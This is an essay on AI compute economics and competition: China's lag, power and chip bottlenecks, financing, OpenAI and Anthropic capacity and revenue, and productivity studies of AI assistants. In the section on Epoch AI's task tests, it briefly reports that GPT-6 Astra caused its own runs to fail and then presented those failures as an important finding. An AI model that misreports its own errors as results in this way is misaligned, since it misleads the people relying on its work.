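One interpretation is that developers with less compute kept the gap small through ingenuity. They have stayed within months of the frontier for three years with a tenth of the compute, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot trained models that came close to far more expensive ones. That is hard to explain if only compute matters, especially since xAI used about a hundred times as much compute as Alibaba and gained almost nothing from it.

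The other reading is that scarce compute kept these developers behind. Over the same three years, none of them took first place on Epoch AI's index, despite their talent and their access to American methods and model outputs. K3, the model that seemed to close the gap, was almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. Mowshowitz thinks K3 performed in practice about as well as one would expect from a Kimi model with that many parameters, so Moonshot seems to have advanced partly by building a larger model.

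The two readings are compatible, because efficiency and compute enter the same formula. If a developer gets e times as much out of its compute as the leader, a gap of r lasts for

t = ln(r/e) / ln(g)

With r = 10, g = 12 and e = 2.3, the lag is seven months. Without the efficiency advantage, it would be 11 months. With equal compute and the same advantage, the formula gives the Chinese developers a four-month lead, but that is almost certainly wrong because part of the advantage comes from distilling and copying the leaders, which would no longer help a developer that had overtaken them.

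Nobody has measured how much of the factor of 2.3 comes from copying and how much from original work. A crackdown on distillation could help separate the two. If American developers stopped Chinese companies from collecting their models' outputs, and the lag then grew while the compute ratio stayed the same, copying must have been important. But the ratio may change. Epoch AI expects American developers to open data centres with millions of chips each, while export controls and slow growth in domestic chip production hold back their Chinese rivals, which have enough electricity. It thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

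## Electricity, chips and money as limits on compute

American developers don't face export controls, but they still can't get all the compute they want. A new data centre can't do useful work until it has electricity, chips and the money to pay for both. A shortage of any of these can slow AI progress, but it changes who leads only if it hits some developers harder than others.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, Axios reported. The downtime drove some business customers to competitors, according to Whizy Kim. The shortage was largely a forecasting mistake. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and Anthropic had reserved too little.

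### Cheap electricity saves little

One gigawatt running for a full year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $0.5 billion.

Building and equipping the same gigawatt costs far more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the figure at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. Anthropic's borrowing points to a similar amount. In its study of the company's financing, Epoch AI found that investors had committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. They had also lent $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Chips and buildings together therefore cost roughly $45 billion per gigawatt. The table spreads the cost of the chips over the five years of Anthropic's lease and the cost of the buildings over an assumed 15 years:

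| One gigawatt | Up front | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and racks | $34.5 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Data centre | $10.6 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour | | $0.5 billion |

Electricity makes up 6% to 7% of the yearly total. Adding interest would lower that share, and adding the power for cooling would raise it. A developer with free electricity could afford only about 7% more capacity, compared with OpenAI's 36% lead over Anthropic in 2025.

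### Getting power by a given date

Waiting for electricity costs AI developers much more than paying a high price for it. If the chips for a one-gigawatt site arrive before the power does, each month of delay wastes about $0.6 billion in chip leases. That is more than the site would spend on electricity in a year, so developers have good reason to pay extra to get power sooner.

Before a site this large can draw power from the grid, the utility has to study the effect and often has to build new lines or substations. Joshua Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, reports that Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that transformers, turbines, generators and other equipment can take years to obtain. Epoch AI points out that empty land is no substitute for a site with a large power connection and permits.

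In November 2025, data centre builders told reporters that many gigawatt-size projects were behind schedule, according to The Information's *AI Infrastructure*. OpenAI was searching from Wisconsin to Michigan for new sites to get past the power limits of its existing ones (The Information).

Many developers have turned to gas plants on or next to their data centers. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counted 177 gigawatts of such planned capacity, though developers may never build some of it. The group estimates that on-site gas will supply about a quarter of the power at Anthropic's known sites. About 80% of that on-site capacity consists of simple turbines and engines, which waste more fuel than modern gas plants.

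In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators, the largest known purchase of power equipment by an AI company. OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in Texas, had ordered the machines from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic had first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR but took over the orders instead (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*).

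Anthropic's gas generators cost $2 billion per gigawatt, less than 5% of the gigawatt's total cost. Anthropic expects them within two years, while a new customer might have to wait six, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. A developer with enough cash can therefore pay to skip at least part of the queue. But only some places allow on-site gas plants, and Anthropic expects more competition for fuel and pipelines in those places. xAI faces a lawsuit over its turbines in Memphis.

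Another way to get power sooner is to use smaller sites. Anthropic and OpenAI have been looking for data centres of 20 to 30 megawatts while their gigawatt projects lag, as Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*. CNBC's sources said both companies were looking in the Nordic countries and Anthropic was also looking in Britain, according to 李, in *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心*. Sites that already have power can start much sooner.

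By Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, a 25-megawatt site can power about 23,000 H100-equivalents. A developer would need 40 such sites to reach a gigawatt, and couldn't easily combine them for one training run, which usually needs its chips in the same place. Small sites suit inference much better, because separate sites can answer separate requests. Moving customers' requests to them could also free a large site for research.

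These delays don't clearly favour any one American developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for the same kinds of sites in the same places. SpaceXAI used gas to get its data centres running quickly, but this didn't put its models in the lead, and it then rented much of the capacity to rivals with better ones.

Anthropic has adapted to the different waiting times for data centres and chips with a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct. It reserves data-centre space early, because that takes longest to get and is the smaller part of the cost, and orders the chips later, when it has a better idea of demand.

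### China has the power but not the chips

China adds generating capacity much faster than the United States, but Chinese developers are not doing as well as we would expect if access to electricity decided who leads. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. Horinger uses Huawei's own Ascend chips because export controls keep the best American ones out of reach.

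China's experience shows that plentiful electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. For now, more power stations would do little for Chinese developers that lack chips. Electricity could matter more if Chinese factories learned to make advanced chips in large numbers, because China could then probably put them to work faster than the United States could.

### Packaging, memory and rental prices

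In an AI chip, logic does the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to it hold the data, and advanced packaging joins the two with very dense connections. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic and also does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

In 2025, four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. They could get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. They couldn't get much more packaging or memory that way, because other buyers used less than 10% of the supply.

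Packaging was the main bottleneck for AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the scarcest component. All three memory makers have practically sold out, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Memory rose from about half of the four chip designers' component spending at the start of 2024 to two thirds by the end of 2025. Logic may become a more serious bottleneck next, as Nvidia's Rubin and other new chips use more of the capacity at the most advanced factories.

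Google and Amazon design their own chips, but they still need the same memory and packaging as Nvidia, so a shortage of memory or packaging affects every large American developer. It may not affect them equally, because companies that own chips can decide who uses them. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute and also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). So far they have mostly done the opposite. For example, Google has rented chips to Anthropic while Google itself was short of capacity.

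The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Demand grew even faster in early 2026, when chip rental prices rose about 30%. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI calls OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes.

Higher prices shift compute towards developers that can pay, usually those with the fastest-growing sales or the most generous investors. Anthropic could pay, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company attributed the loss mainly to the $5 billion of short-term compute and to $2 billion of charges for matching donations. Compute took 58 cents of each dollar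 of revenue, up from 48 cents in the previous quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic, Amended*. Anthropic lost profit and some customers because it hadn't ordered enough compute in advance, but it still had the top model on Epoch AI's index in November.

### Who can borrow

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres and chips, although its revenue run rate was below $9 billion. According to Epoch AI, investors fund the chips by lending to a company created only for this deal, which buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards repaying the lenders, who have a claim on the chips if Anthropic stops paying.

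Broadcom promised to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such protection and pays 8.5%. Broadcom's promise could be worth at most the difference of 2.75 percentage points to lenders, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid only after the others. Google gave similar support to the data centres' rent.

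Investors arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026, so they were lending against sales it didn't yet have. This is the main reason Epoch AI doesn't expect finance to be the immediate limit. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. Anthropic has also raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

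The Information takes the opposite view. Its introduction to a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda calls capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck. These companies must borrow heavily to build data centres before they can rent out the chips, and few have a supplier like Broadcom to vouch for them. In October, Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. Musk isn't neutral, because his company SpaceX competes with them to rent out compute, but lenders could well trust Anthropic and still distrust a small cloud company.

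The leading developers would still suffer if the smaller companies ran out of money, because the developers rent capacity from them. Anthropic told investors that its suppliers' financing problems could delay or reduce the capacity it has ordered. One $34.9 billion contract with Lambda ends if Lambda can't get a lease on the building.

The companies also depend heavily on each other. Google, for example, invests in Anthropic, sells it compute, backs the rent on its data centres and competes with it. Forlini calls such relationships circular. Because of these ties, trouble at one company could spread to the others.

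A credit crunch is probably the most plausible way for money to change the ranking of the leading AI developers. Google and Meta could keep building for a while with advertising profits, though the largest cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on investment. OpenAI would be in a weaker position because its third-quarter operating loss exceeded its revenue. Anthropic's cash would protect it for longer, but only if its suppliers could still borrow enough to finish their data centres.

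### Firm orders and cancellable ones

Anthropic had committed about $900 billion to compute and infrastructure by November 2026. It expects to pay roughly half before 2030, and some contracts run until 2045. Such totals are a poor guide to how much compute will arrive, because some contracts are much firmer than others.

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Another commitment total of about $213.8 billion depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, or on contracts that a party can end. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this by September 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Its supply therefore looks fairly secure for the next year, but from 2028 it depends much more on whether those conditions are met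 and those contracts continue.

The main exception is the capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX. Either company can end these contracts on 90 days' notice once the initial periods run out in January and March 2027. At full delivery they will cost about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX charges high prices, so its share of Anthropic's computing power is smaller than its share of Anthropic's compute spending. But if SpaceXAI wanted the chips for its own Grok models, it could take a large amount of compute from Anthropic, a competitor, within a few months.

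### Capacity planned for 2027 to 2030

OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which Epoch AI takes to mean about 12. Its Stargate programme has passed its original goal of 10 gigawatts of planned capacity and added projects of 3 gigawatts in Georgia and 8 in Ohio. Better Data Center Project reports that Anthropic had contracts for 15 gigawatts by October 2026, though the group could match only 5.9 to 9.6 of them to particular sites. Peterson (2026), an analyst at 22V Research, estimates from Anthropic's announced deals that the company will have more than 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade.

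| Capacity in gigawatts | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| End of 2026 | 5–6 (outside forecasts) | 5–6 (outside forecasts) |
| End of 2027 | about 12 (OpenAI's plan) | 7–8 (OpenAI's forecast) |
| 2030 | 30 (OpenAI's plan) | over 30 (Peterson) |

On these figures, the gap would be widest in 2027, when OpenAI would have about 1.6 times Anthropic's capacity, and the two would be about level by 2030. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, the time-lead formula converts the 2027 gap into a lead of about ten weeks. This may overstate OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI made its forecast for Anthropic in April, before most of Anthropic's new deals.

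The companies may not reach these totals. At $45 billion per gigawatt, going from 5.5 gigawatts to 30 would cost each company about $1.1 trillion. Landlords and lenders would pay most of that at first and recover it through rent over many years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of 250 gigawatts by 2033, which would cost about $11 trillion at the same price. The Information considers that target unlikely.

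Even if both companies meet their plans for 2030, their growth will slow. Going from 5.5 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 30 at the end of 2030 means growing about 1.5-fold a year, whereas OpenAI grew threefold a year in 2024 and 2025. If each gigawatt also provides about a third more computing power every year, as it has recently, their compute would roughly double each year instead of quadrupling.

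### When the leaders run out of headroom

The leading developers have been able to grow faster than the world's supply of chips because other companies still use most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The rest served purposes such as recommending posts, generating images and running other companies' models.

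To show how long this headroom might last, Epoch AI supposes that the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year. After t years it is:

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

The two companies' share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and more than 80% after five. The result depends heavily on how fast the world's total grows. If it grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the share would double in about a year and a half, and the two companies would need the entire supply after three and a half years.

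The companies' own plans imply that they would have room to grow for longer. If their compute only doubled each year after 2026 while the world's total kept growing 2.5-fold, their share would shrink. But both companies have kept adding to their orders, so their plans for 2030 may be out of date well before then.

Once the headroom is gone, the leaders' compute can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its investment every year, even allowing for better chips. Investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US economy. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, it still doesn't expect progress to stop,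 because constant spending adds chips every year and researchers can keep improving their methods.

The limit could then affect developers much more unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic can now both expand by outbidding companies outside the frontier. Without that option, each could increase its compute faster than the total supply grows only by taking chips from the other or from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Long contracts and ownership of chips would matter more, and a developer that had ordered too little could no longer fix the mistake within months by paying more.

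Slower compute growth would also make existing leads in methods and compute last longer. If shared methods become three times as efficient each year and compute grows fourfold, a developer twice as efficient as a rival with the same compute is a little over three months ahead. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, that lead would be about four months.

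## How useful ChatGPT and similar assistants are

Extra compute costs about $45 billion per gigawatt, so it is worth buying only if the resulting models do something valuable. Sceptics argue that people use ChatGPT and similar assistants widely but get little more done as a result, so a developer gains little by spending more to build a better model. This argument assumes that better assistants won't be much more useful, which could be wrong even if the sceptics are right about today's assistants.

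### The sceptics of 2024 and their successors

The best-known estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over by the average saving on that work:

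4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

He arrived at 4.6% by assuming that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that businesses would find 23% of those worth automating within the decade. If businesses automated all of the affected tasks at the same saving, productivity would rise by about 2.9% rather than 0.66%. Lower costs favor more automation, and Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has since fallen about 13-fold a year. Even a 0.66% gain would be worth about $200 billion a year in an economy the size of the United States, but the industry was investing nearly $1 trillion a year by 2026.

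Jim Covello, head of stock research at Goldman Sachs, made a version of this argument from an investor's perspective in the same year. Companies were planning to spend about a trillion dollars on AI, and he asked what trillion-dollar problem it would solve. He thought AI was too expensive for the simple jobs it could do and not good enough for complex ones.

More recent sceptics can cite measurements. Dubach (2026) cites an experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI, and argues that faster coding can't speed up software development much because most of the work isn't coding. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, even Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), who expect much more from AI, describe a "productivity paradox" in which AI beats people on more and more benchmarks while its economic impact seems to grow more slowly.

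### What people ask ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, was the first comprehensive analysis of OpenAI's own usage data. The researchers randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from consumer accounts and used AI models to sort them by purpose, so that no person read them. Requests for guidance made up 28.3% of the messages, writing 28.1% and requests for information 21.3%, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*.

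Most ChatGPT messages are unrelated to work, and the non-work share rose from 53% in June 2024 to over 70% a year later, PPC Land reported. Work use rises with education, from 37% of messages among users without a bachelor's degree to 48% among those with graduate education, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

People use ChatGPT a great deal for work, even though under 30% of messages are about it. By July 2025, 700 million people were sending about 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each, so about 5 billion a week were about work. Work use was also growing, though more slowly than personal use. The sample leaves out business accounts, which are probably used mostly for work. Productivity statistics also mostly miss the value of free personal advice.

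In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled, and it released a tool for exploring ChatGPT usage, based on metadata from 8.3 million messages.

Message counts don't measure whether answers save people time, but a survey comes slightly closer. In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults whether AI now did all or nearly all of any task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one of ten tasks, though only 7.1% said so for the most common one, analysing data. So AI has replaced some paid work.

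### Experiments with programmers and office workers

A randomised trial can show whether AI itself changes how fast people work, because chance decides who may use it. In the experiment that Dubach cites, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, defined the effect as:

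S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The programmers took 19% longer with AI, so a one-hour task took about 71 minutes. (The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% corrects for that.) They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

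Screen recordings suggest why the work took longer. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. Becker and colleagues therefore warned against generalising. AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

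METR repeated its experiment from August 2025 with 57 programmers and newer tools. The ten returning programmers needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones needed 4% less. Both margins of error include no effect, but METR (2026) thinks the true gain was probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some participants.

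In a reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speed-up from AI across all tasks and 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted a substantial time saving. If programmers could predict which tasks would benefit, the tasks they held back from the experiment would probably have raised the average.

Trials of other office work found larger gains, even with much older models. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave about half of some 450 professionals access to ChatGPT for short writing tasks. Those with access took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work about 18% higher. In a trial of 758 consultants the same year, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that those using GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster on problems that suited the model. On a problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities,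 they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants working without it.

Participants in these trials worked on short assignments that the researchers designed. Becker and colleagues make the same point about earlier coding experiments, which found savings of 21% and 56%. In one of them, programmers built a very basic web server, a task that probably resembled many examples in the AI's training data. Such trials measure the effect of AI reliably, but on tasks that may be unusually easy for it.

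### Why faster coding produces fewer extra releases

Studies of whole companies cover months of ordinary work, though the companies seldom assign AI at random. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its programmers to use AI to double their number of accepted pull requests (proposed changes to the code) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. Their average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

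AI didn't necessarily cause all of that rise. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues, and the estimated gain shrank as the comparison became stricter:

| Comparison | Gain in pull requests |
|---|---|
| All active developers, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09-fold |
| Each developer against their own past, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72-fold |
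| The same, after removing changes that affected everyone in a given month | 1.46-fold |
| Average effect of adopting AI, against developers who had not yet adopted it | 1.14- to 1.18-fold |

He and colleagues prefer the estimate of 1.46. They think the lowest estimates are too low because the methods behind them treat much of the company-wide rise in early 2026 as unrelated to AI. But neither of the two lowest estimates clearly differs from zero, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

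The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Part of this gap may exist because developers who get more done have more occasions to use AI.

The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the company didn't have to undo a larger share of them. Reviewers had more work because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew only by half. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and AI reviewed most of the rest. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. They did not measure the value of the additional code.

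Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source projects. After the projects adopted AI, the average number of pull requests rose from 5.1 to 6.3, but the number accepted fell from 4.1 to 3.9.

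Counts of AI-written code can greatly exaggerate its effect. In September 2026, programmers published 16.46 million changes credited to an AI tool on the code-sharing site GitHub, about 20 times as many as a year earlier. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cautions that such public activity doesn't show how much more usable software anyone produced.

Part of the difference between coding activity and releases is simple arithmetic. If coding takes up a share p of a project and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole project becomes this many times as fast:

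1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is known as Amdahl's law. Dubach puts coding at 25–35% of software development, so coding twice as fast makes the whole project only 1.14 to 1.21 times as fast, and even instant coding would make it at most 1.54 times as fast. The results of Demirer and colleagues fit this well. If coding were 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast would make the whole project 1.3 times as fast. The match is partly luck, because the 2.8 comes from a 180% increase in activity, which isn't the same as speed, and that was the largest increase they found. The limit rises if AI takes over testing, review or planning.

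Wages are a less direct measure of usefulness than performance on a task. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time. The study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and ruled out an average effect larger than 2%.

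The samples are large and the records reliable, so the result is good evidence that chatbots had not changed Danish pay by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence that they weren't useful. A 3% time saving could hardly raise pay much more than 3%, and workers may have used the time for other tasks or for a break. The data were also collected before most workers could use AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

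### Giving whole tasks to the best models

Studies of workers take so long that the models they cover are usually out of date by publication. Tests of the models alone are much faster. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task without help, Mantell and Stewart reported.

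Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria Epoch AI applies to its employees. This score doesn't measure how much work they would save, because a person still has to find and fix their mistakes. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 designed a graphic so crowded that it was hard to read.

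Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the employee standard when Hong tested them in November. Both tests measured what models can do alone on tasks set by one small research group, which also judged the results. They don't show how much time an employee could save by working with the models.

AI's usefulness may rise abruptly once it gets a task right reliably enough that nobody has to check every detail. Epoch AI dropped one task, making a basic chart, from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that work. As recently as February, AI had failed every task when Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to automate parts of his job. Asked to move an article from Google Docs to two websites, it transferred some of the text but had trouble with the footnotes. Epoch AI published Ho's forecast that AI had a 10% chance of doing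 his whole job by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the middle of 2028.

A much broader test gave milder results. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), at MIT, tested AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations and collected over 17,000 evaluations from people who do those jobs. They found that performance was already high and improving steadily across many kinds of work. But the work was usually "minimally sufficient", according to *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026). That may be enough for an internal email but not for a report for a paying client.

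Test tasks also come with clear instructions and all the necessary materials, which real work often lacks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three such tests and concluded that progress on them should go along with real usefulness, but that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job. One was the Remote Labor Index, the set of freelance projects of which the best agent at first completed only 2.5%. In mid-2026, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the best agents were still below 5% and that the number had "barely moved". The best result has since reached 15.8%, so sceptical verdicts on AI can go out of date within months.

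### Does usefulness depend on the model or the product?

Even if the assistants are useful, it doesn't follow that more compute makes them more useful. The best evidence that a better model helps is METR's randomised comparison of Fable 5 with the older Opus 4.6, which found a 1.8-fold speed-up. OpenAI's own tests suggest a similar improvement. On a set of computer tasks such as filling in forms, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities needed for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

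None of these comparisons separates the effect of compute from the effect of methods. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute, so a more useful model doesn't necessarily require a larger training run.

For other tasks, the obstacle is missing information rather than a weak model. Epoch AI went through some emails that one of its researchers had received and asked why AI hadn't answered them. In several cases, an AI couldn't have known whether he wanted the job on offer, when he was free or what he had discussed with the sender before. A larger training run wouldn't supply any of this information, but a product could supply some of it if he trusted it with his calendar and messages.

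Results from He and colleagues also seem to favour products and working habits. The company's developers gained more as they used AI more, but AI users didn't clearly pull further ahead of non-users after any of three new Claude models came out. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer parts of the code and only 12% in parts from before 2022, where the effect could have been due to chance. So how the company organises its code may matter a good deal. The result about new models is weak, however, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. The method also can't detect improvements that helped everyone at once, such as better automatic review.

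How much a better model helps depends on the task. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for long or difficult tasks, but thinks it is not appreciably better than the weaker Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Kan and colleagues write that its price is already not worth paying for many tasks. Most ChatGPT messages ask for advice, information or help with writing. Many of these tasks probably have the kind of ceiling Fogelson and colleagues describe, so a larger training run would help less with them than with programming or research.

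Even a well-designed product needs compute to run, and people who find an assistant useful tend to use it more. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while output per developer rose about 1.7-fold. At the April level of spending, Claude Code for 500 developers would cost about $5 million a year. The spending bought inference rather than training, and Anthropic couldn't supply enough inference in the spring of 2026.

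## Product quality, distribution and price in the market for AI

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue while running short of inference capacity. It had less compute than OpenAI and far fewer users, so something else must explain its revenue. The obvious candidates are its products and its choice of customers, but sales at both companies also seem to have depended on how well customers liked the latest models.

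### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

In a December 2025 interview, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue passing OpenAI's within a year was perhaps the most likely outcome, and added, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center" (Fortune, 2026). That month, Anthropic projected a run rate of $32 billion for the end of 2026. The Information reported that the run rate had passed $30 billion by early April, up from $19 billion about a month earlier.

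| Run rate, in billions of dollars | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 9 | about 21 |
| Around the start of March 2026 | 19 | over 25 |
| Early April | over 30 | |
| May | 47 | |
| End of July | 65 | over 40 |
| End of September | 71 | about 50 |
| End of October | 81 | |
| End of November | | about 50 |

OpenAI's latest figure was about 20% below the company's own target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The figure comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

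The two columns are not quite comparable. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) explains that OpenAI calculates its run rate much as Anthropic does, by adding subscription income to a projection of recent usage. But the companies count cloud sales differently, and OpenAI's $50 billion would be about $70 billion by a method close to Anthropic's. Anthropic's figure can also include money from customers it later finds to have broken its rules, according to Ehsan.

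Anthropic also leads in quarterly revenue, which in the third quarter was about 12 times as high as a year earlier.

### Epoch AI's forecast of the crossing

In February 2026, Epoch AI forecast that Anthropic's annualized revenue would match OpenAI's in August 2026, at about $43 billion, if both companies kept growing at their past rates. The 90% interval ran from February 2026 to April 2027. Epoch fitted an exponential curve to each company's annualized revenue from the date it first reported $1 billion. Anthropic's had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold.

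Anthropic seemed to have slowed to sevenfold growth since July 2025, and extending that trend moved the crossing to December. The companies themselves were planning for less growth than the trends implied. OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026, and Anthropic for fourfold at most.

By the companies' own figures, Anthropic passed OpenAI around April, four months before the central forecast and well within the interval. If we raise OpenAI's figures by 40%, the difference between $50 billion and $70 billion, OpenAI was still ahead in April, with about $35 billion, and Anthropic passed it between then and the end of July. That adjustment may be too large for the spring, though, because The Information thought Anthropic was probably ahead in April even after allowing for some of the accounting differences.

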